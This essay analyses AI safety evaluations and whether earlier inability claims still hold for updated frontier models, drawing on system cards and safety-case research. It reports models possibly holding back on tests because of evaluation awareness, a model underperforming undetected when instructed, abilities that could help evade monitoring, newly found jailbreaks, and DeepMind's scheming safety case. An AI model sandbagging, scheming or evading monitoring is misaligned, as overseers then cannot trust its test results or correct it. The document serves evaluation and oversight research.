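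OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card has new test results for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's conclusions that both Astra and the smaller Sol met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology and chemistry. Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met the High threshold for self-improvement, which Sol did not meet.

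Once a model has passed a capability threshold, its developer no longer has to defend a claim that the model falls short of it. GPT-6 Astra had met the Critical cybersecurity threshold in September, so OpenAI was not relying on GPT-6.2 Astra being any weaker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company first thought that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level, and became convinced after gathering more evidence and running additional evaluations. In biology, OpenAI claimed that the new models fell short of Critical, so good elicitation mattered most there.

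According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2's scores on those tests hardly changed, falling slightly for the High threshold and rising a little overall for Critical. Mowshowitz doubted that the models deserved the Critical rating but worried that they might be holding back. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz suspected that similar scores might become more misleading as evaluation awareness increases.

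*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three tests that were new to Turner. In Bio-Probe, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model estimates the chance that an experiment will support a hypothesis. EUREKA-Bench measures whether the model can develop accurate and novel methods in computational biology. In the third test, the model carries out as much as it can of a simulated laboratory project on three harmless organisms. A model is less likely to have seen the answers to new tests, but these tests can reveal an update's effect only if testers also run them on the older version. OpenAI did this for alignment in September, when it revised some of its evaluations and published GPT-6 Astra's results on the revised ones.

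SecureBio, an outside tester, also examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, comparing variants built on the same checkpoint, including a helpful-only one. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological capability and no distinct jump. SecureBio received access on October 26, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the launch.

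The safeguards had changed more. When SecureBio tested earlier models with OpenAI's external biological filters switched off, the models still refused requests to evade screening. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested the same way, rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards refused throughout, so testing only those would have missed the weakness. OpenAI would also have been wrong to assume from the earlier tests that the early variant would refuse without the filters.

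OpenAI reused more of its earlier work for a smaller release. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports that the company kept the safeguards described in the original GPT-5.6 system card after concluding that neither updated model reached High in self-improvement. OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning effort available to users, since most people use the model that way, and capability at the highest. This separates default behaviour from elicitable capability well. But the company said the capability tests were meant to get "an upper bound of capabilities", although even a score at maximum effort is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

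### How a weak light test can hide a large gain

If a developer uses a light test to decide whether to run the thorough one, the light test's errors can go unnoticed. When the light test wrongly shows a small change, the developer runs no further tests, so nobody finds out that the change was large. This would have happened in the earlier constructed example if the developer had used the old recipe as a screen.

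The effect on a trigger like Anthropic's fourfold rule can be worked out with a simple assumption. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to a well-elicited score. A fourfold increase then adds 10 × log₁₀4, or about 6 points, so the developer orders the thorough test whenever the light score rises by 6 points. Now suppose the light test brings out only a fraction f of the new version's gain. The light score will rise by 6 points only when the true gain reaches 6/f, which corresponds to an increase in effective compute of

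4^(1/f).

If f is 1, the trigger works at a fourfold increase, as intended. If f is ½, it works only at a sixteenfold increase (4²). A version with a true tenfold gain would then show a rise of 5 points and would not get the thorough test.

With 100 tasks and scores near 50%, chance also gives the difference between two independent scores a standard error of about 7 points, so the test cannot reliably detect a rise of 6. About 1,250 tasks would reduce the standard error to 2 points. Running that many is practical for automated multiple-choice questions but much less so for the long tasks on which new versions may have improved most.

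The light test is also likely to fail on the updates that most need thorough testing. It misses little when a new version improves evenly on short questions, but much more when refusals hide the gains or the gains appear only on long tasks. A developer therefore cannot use the test's record on one kind of update to estimate how often it will fail on another.

A series of small updates can add up to a large one without setting off a trigger. If each update multiplies effective compute by 1.5, four updates multiply it by 1.5⁴, or about five. A developer that compares each model with the previous release would see only 1.5-fold gains and never reach a trigger set at a fourfold rise. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would have caught the increase, because it compared each model with the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment.

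Under version 3.4, Anthropic compares a new model with all models whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in system cards, so the point of comparison can move forward with every release. This would be a problem if several system cards in a row relied on each other's conclusions, but not if each contains its own thorough analysis, as the Opus 5.5 card largely seems to for weapons and hacking.

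Calendar rules offer some protection because they do not depend on a test result. Under the old Anthropic policy, six months of accumulated improvements were enough to require a comprehensive assessment, even if every automated score was unchanged. The current Risk Reports also follow the calendar, though Anthropic could in principle reuse existing results in them. The EU's six-month rule has a weakness, since a signatory can avoid the update if lightweight benchmarks help to show that its model is similarly safe or safer.

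### The case for testing less often

Developers have a good reason not to run every test on every update. In 2025, Anthropic aimed to finish a comprehensive assessment and the resulting decision within about a month. OpenAI's four documents in autumn 2026 came out on average 19 days apart, so a month of testing for each would have overlapped, and the same few specialists in biology or hacking would have had to work on several at once. Some of the updates would barely have justified a month of testing, because a determined attacker will probably choose a stronger model already on sale over a small, cheap one that is clearly weaker.

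In line with this argument, the Code of Practice lets signatories reuse earlier work and test lightly between full assessments. This is reasonable as long as the developer has good evidence that an update is minor. But that evidence often comes from the light test, and weak elicitation makes updates look smaller than they are.

Anthropic argues for fewer, more careful tests because rushed teams get low scores, which then support false claims of inability. On this view, testing twice as often would only add more such scores. The argument is plausible, and METR's hurried test of o1 supports it. But Anthropic's evidence is its own experience, mainly that three extra days improved one round of testing. It has published no comparison of the two schedules on the same models.

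With a longer interval between tests, gains in what people can elicit also go undetected for longer. If a gain is equally likely to arise at any time, the average delay before the next tests is half the interval, so going from three months to six lengthens it from six weeks to three months. At the historical rate cited earlier, with METR's time horizon doubling every four months, time horizons would grow by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, in three months and 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in six. Those figures describe successive new models, so they overstate the risk of waiting to retest an unchanged one. They are more relevant to a model that its developer keeps updating under the same name, and a six-month interval chosen in 2024 is harder to defend for such a model today.

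Testing often and testing carefully conflict less than they seem to, because some of the most valuable elicitation takes little effort. Running every light test on a helpful-only version, at the highest reasoning effort and with several attempts per question, would remove refusals and short answers as causes of a low score and prevent omissions like those Anthropic admitted in 2024. Strong models can now write scaffolds for weaker ones, so staff time may also limit testing less than it did when Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests.

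Developers could also estimate how often the screen misses a capability gain by thoroughly testing a random sample of the updates that did not trigger it. The sample would have to be random because staff would otherwise pick the updates they already suspected. They would need many such tests to learn much. If ten tests found no hidden gain, the true failure rate among those updates could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, because a screen that failed 26% of the time would pass ten checks in a row about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰).

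## When can an old inability claim stand for the updated model?

A developer that skips thorough testing after an update relies on its conclusions about an earlier version. If it concluded that the earlier version could not do a harmful task, that claim applies to the new version only if every step of the supporting argument still holds.

### The steps of an inability argument

Developers can set out the argument in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers are supposed to keep a safety case current from the start of development until they decommission the system.

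*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) illustrates the main kinds of argument using the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument would be that the robber is an infant, and a control argument would be that the robber is in jail.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an inability argument for cyberattacks. The argument starts with a harm scenario that names an attacker, a method and a target, such as a person without hacking skills who uses the model to break into the software of critical infrastructure. Testing this directly would be dangerous, so the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that need the same skills. Here they are puzzles in which the solver must retrieve a hidden string from a practice system. The developer estimates how well unskilled people and cybersecurity apprentices do on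 the puzzles with only an internet search, then elicits the model's performance with effort matching the attacker's. If the model can't raise an unskilled person to the apprentice's level, the developer concludes that the scenario poses no unacceptable risk.

An update can break any step of this argument:

| Step | What the developer argues | How an update can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm scenario | These attackers and methods cover the easiest ways to cause the harm | New tools or longer independent work open an easier way |
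| Proxy tasks | A model that fails these tasks would also fail at the real one | The new version can cause the harm without the tested skill |
| Elicited scores | The testers got as much from the model as the attackers could | The old recipe leaves a larger gap on the new version |
| Margin | The score is far enough below the threshold to allow for errors and later progress | The update's gain uses up the margin |
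| Conclusion | The model can't do the harmful task now and won't be able to before the next assessment | The developer did not have this kind of change in mind |

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later work attach probabilities. If the five steps were independent and each had a 99% chance of being sound, the whole argument would have a 95% chance (0.99⁵). If an update lowered each step's chance to 95%, the whole argument's chance would fall to 77% (0.95⁵), although no single step would look much worse.

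Three grounds can justify keeping the claim without repeating all this work, and a fourth makes the claim unnecessary.

### The old margin is larger than any plausible gain

The new version's capability is the old score plus two unknowns, which are the elicitation gap that the old test left and whatever the update added. So C(new) < T holds exactly when

T − S(old, e) > G(old, e) + [C(new) − C(old)].

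The developer knows the left side, the old margin, and has to estimate the largest value the right side could have. In the earlier constructed example, the old margin was 19 points and the right side was at least 13.

Clymer and colleagues recommend measuring the margin with easier versions of the task and with its component steps. A model that fails even those is far from doing the full task. But they warn that later scaffolds are hard to rule out, so the margin has to be large.

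Google DeepMind leaves such a margin by setting alert thresholds below its critical capability levels. According to its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular tests will not reach the critical level either. This assumption is sound only if the gap between the threshold and the critical level is larger than any gain possible between tests.

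Better elicitation alone can eliminate a large margin. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a 2024 test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common kind of software flaw. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. If the threshold had been 50%, the 45-point margin would have disappeared without any update to the model.

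Margins can also disappear between releases. OpenAI judged in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, that the model did not reach the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. Seventy-five days later it released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports. OpenAI had tested the new model, but anyone who had applied the September claim to it without testing would have been wrong.

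Once a model is in the margin between the alert threshold and the critical level, a developer can no longer use that margin to extend the model's inability claim to an updated version. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that a Google model crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but stayed below the critical level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports the same result for a later model. Any successor to such a model needs its own thorough test.

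### A stronger model already stayed below the threshold

If a developer has thoroughly elicited a reference model and found it below the threshold, a weaker model should be below it too. This argument requires separate support for each inequality in C(new) ≤ C(reference) < T, where C is capability and T is the threshold. Anthropic used this kind of comparison in July 2026 for Claude Opus 5. Because Opus 5 was an upgrade to Opus 4.8, Anthropic could not apply the older model's results to it. Anthropic instead observed that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk.

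A stronger model's failure on a test can show that a weaker model would also fail only if the stronger model is better at the dangerous skill in question, not just better overall. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly released, yet Astra scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on two biology tests. Astra scored 0.0% and Sol 7.6% at predicting which proteins bind to a target, and Astra scored 11.3% and Sol 13.7% at designing DNA sequences. If a developer had argued that a small model must fail the protein test because Astra scored zero, Sol's score would have contradicted the argument. Flaws in the tests may explain part of this reversal, since OpenAI found problems with both and retired them.

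A small gain in general capability can also come with a large gain on a specific task. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's internal Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on an index of general capability, worth about a month of progress, but made a big jump on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

To apply an old inability claim to an updated model, a developer needs a reason to expect the new version to be weaker, as well as a comparison of scores. The new version's score is only a lower bound on its capability, so a low score could miss abilities it has. The argument is strongest when the new version is a compressed copy of the reference model, which has had no chance to learn anything new, and much less convincing when it is a separately trained model of similar size.

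### The change cannot plausibly add the skill

Some updates can't raise C(v). If a developer only rewrites the system prompt or lowers the default reasoning effort, and attackers could already choose those settings, every recipe that works on the new version also worked on the old one. The Claude Code changes of spring 2026 were close to this case. The old inability claim can then stand without a new test, but showing this requires a complete account of what changed, which outsiders rarely have.

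An old inability claim has less support once further training has changed the weights. A developer could still reasonably argue that a few thousand examples of polite customer service teach no virology. But calling an update "only post-training" doesn't show that it is harmless, since developers now get much of their models' improvement from post-training.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) notes that even benign updates can have severe unintended effects, most notably the loss of earlier skills and of alignment. Such losses are not evidence that harmless training teaches dangerous skills. They matter when the inability claim depended on unlearning, because later fine-tuning on harmless material could restore the knowledge, as it did in the relearning studies described earlier.

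*Provably Safe Model Updates* proposes constraining training so that the updated model meets a written specification with a guaranteed probability. This suits requirements such as keeping accuracy on earlier tasks. An inability claim is harder to write as such a specification, because it covers prompts, tools and scaffolds nobody has thought of yet.

Changes outside the weights need the same scrutiny. If the old version failed because it lacked information and had no way to look it up during testing, adding a search tool can invalidate the claim even if the weights stay the same.

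### The argument now rests on safeguards

A developer can also stop claiming inability and argue that its safeguards prevent misuse of the capability. OpenAI did this for cybersecurity in 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By September 3, it had rated Astra Critical and released it with stronger protections.

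An old inability claim that relies on safeguards can stand only if the safeguards work on the new version and the weights stay secret, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. A developer that publishes its weights therefore can't use safeguards to support the claim.

Control arguments also depend on inability claims. Clymer and colleagues give them the same structure as inability arguments, except that the developer claims that users and the model are unable to get around the controls. An update can break that claim too. When OpenAI reran known jailbreaks against Astra, it found no material weakening, but its searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks. The company added mitigations for them. Rerunning old attacks, like rerunning an old elicitation recipe, misses weaknesses that only new techniques would reveal.

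Monitoring can weaken too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra could underperform in evaluations undetected when testers instructed it to. Britain's AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra succeeds in evading it.

### Why unchanged answers are not enough

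If the new version answers ordinary prompts just as the old one did, that is not a fifth ground for letting the old claim stand, because it concerns S(v, e0), while an inability claim is about C(v).

Unchanged answers to plain dangerous questions are weak evidence that an update added no dangerous skill, because refusal training can make the answers look the same whether or not the skill is there. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that an update added such a skill, and that the answers would look the same 95% of the time if it did and 98% of the time if it did not. Finding the same answers lowers the 10% only to 9.7%. Unchanged scores after a fresh elicitation effort on both versions would be much stronger evidence, but getting them means repeating the test.

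### Can tests set an upper limit at all?

All three ways of keeping an inability claim assume that the developer established it for some earlier model. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests cannot establish such a claim. They see no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited everything a model can do, and the Naptime result shows how far off a test can be. A model may also have parts of a dangerous skill and pick up the rest from material in its prompt, so its failures on separate parts may not show that it lacks the whole skill.

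Barnett and Thiergart's argument succeeds against any claim about everything a model could ever do. The best reply is the narrower claim that attackers with a stated budget are unlikely to reach the threshold. A developer can support this claim by giving its testers at least as large a budget. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle for human misuse, because the testers only have to beat the attackers. Testers can have advantages over attackers, such as a helpful-only version and access to fine-tuning, as long as nobody steals the weights. In 2024, however, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that actual evaluations fell short of this standard.

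A simple model shows how much the reply can deliver. Suppose n independent teams, each comparable to an attacker, all fail to reach the threshold. At 95% confidence, the share of such teams that would succeed is at most

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If all 20 teams fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on a similar team's chance of success, q, is about 14%. Lowering q to 1% would take 299 teams, all failing. Even then, if 100 groups of attackers each had a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. The inability claim therefore also has to rest on how far below the threshold the teams finished. If all 20 finished far below it, a similar team is much less likely to reach it than if several had come close.

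The reply is weakest when applied to governments. Goemans and colleagues note that a state may hold private data, such as a collection of unpublished software flaws, that would make its fine-tuning more effective than the testers'. They suggest setting conservative thresholds to compensate.

Testers cannot rely on matching an attacker's resources when the concern is a misaligned model acting on its own. There is no attacker to match, and the model might use abilities that no human tester has managed to bring out.

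### Google DeepMind's case on scheming

Google DeepMind attempted an inability argument of that kind in its 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerned scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both basic awareness of its situation and a top human's skill at acting unnoticed. It used proxy tasks to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

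Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the argument as if the company had relied on it to deploy the model. They could not establish whether it had. They praised the company for publishing the case and its tests, but found weaknesses at every step:

- **Harm scenario.** The company did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers adopted their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. They could not tell whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant one laboratory or all of Google.
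- **The need for stealth.** In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and nobody had to hide anything. The reviewers also cite a faulty software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012.
- **Test results.** The reviewers judged that the scores gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on these tasks. They gave only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment.
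- **Duration.** The case did not include a justified period of validity or describe the behaviour that would invalidate it.

The CrowdStrike example is the stronger of the two, since Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both examples show that one change through a privileged channel can cause enormous damage under ordinary oversight, but both were accidents, so they don't show what a scheming model would do. A model that needs to act only once has less need to stay hidden for long.

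The case has no stated period of validity, which matters most for the next version, because that version would need a new case. Situational awareness makes a model more useful, so the company is working to increase some of the abilities that the case depends on the model lacking. An update could therefore plausibly add the skill. The old margin cannot support the claim for the new version either, because nobody has shown how the test scores relate to the level at which harm becomes possible.

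One round of reviewing an inability claim took six people about one day a week for three months, which is longer than the gap between many releases. The reviewers' method included writing counter-arguments for why the model might be unsafe, much like the "risk cases" that Clymer and colleagues wanted independent teams to prepare. Keeping these counter-arguments and checking them against each new version would probably be quicker than starting again.

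### Models that keep learning after release

So far, each version has been a fixed set of weights. In continual learning, a model's weights change while people use it, so no single moment marks a new version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from its users. Security researchers legitimately discuss software flaws with it, and after six months it knows more about attacks than it did when evaluators tested it. Other users push back against refusals, usually for good reasons, and it learns to refuse less.

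The article proposes limits on how far a model may drift from its tested state before it must be evaluated again. The idea is sensible, but the developer has to choose what to measure. A small change in the weights can greatly affect a skill, so the limits should include elicited scores on the dangerous tasks.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that, for operators, the main drawback of continual learning is "loss of certification", not computing time, because test reports and approvals refer to one exact file. The paper describes a way for a compressed model to keep learning while the file it ships stays the same. The reports and approvals would then still apply to the shipped file, but an inability claim could still become false, because a model that has learned something can do things that the tested one could not.

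*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds that safety properties verified for individual updates may not hold when the updates are combined, especially when a system's memories, weights, tools and permissions change together. Testing each change separately would miss this. According to the Oxford article, leading models did not yet have continual learning at scale in January 2026, and it was still some way off.

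### The inability claims that remain

In 2024, the usual argument for releasing a model was that it was unable to do dangerous things, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) used this argument in its sketch of an early safety case. Clymer and colleagues already doubted that the argument would last, because a model able to do half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. Around the start of 2025, the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year", according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*.

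That was early for some risks, but the direction was right. When Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could do an entry-level researcher's job, its automated tests had largely stopped being informative. METR found in its updated review that the company's conclusion depended mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. In its original review, METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported the conclusion that the risk was very low. By April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the company's threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons, according to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the tests.

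Several inability claims from 2026 remain:

| Developer and model | Claim | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Below Critical in biology and chemistry | The thresholds are provisional |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Sol | Below High in AI self-improvement | Astra, from the same release, is at High |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | Can't help with novel biological or chemical weapons | Better elicitation might overcome the weaknesses Anthropic saw |
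| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Below the threshold for automated research | Anthropic calls its own assessment uncertain |
| Anthropic, models in the August Risk Report | Unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | A model with such capabilities could mislead the tests |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the critical level in cybersecurity | It has crossed the alert threshold |

OpenAI's claim about biology shows how hard it would be to apply an old inability claim to an updated model. Its September card for GPT-6 Astra relied on four tests of predicting laboratory results, three of them new. On one, which concerns viruses used to deliver genes, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. A simple baseline scored 0.288, so Astra was about three-quarters of the way from the baseline to the threshold. It was further from the threshold on the other three tests. OpenAI calls its thresholds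 preliminary, and for the three new tests it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It also expects to change the tests and thresholds. If it does, a margin measured in September will be of little use for judging a later model.
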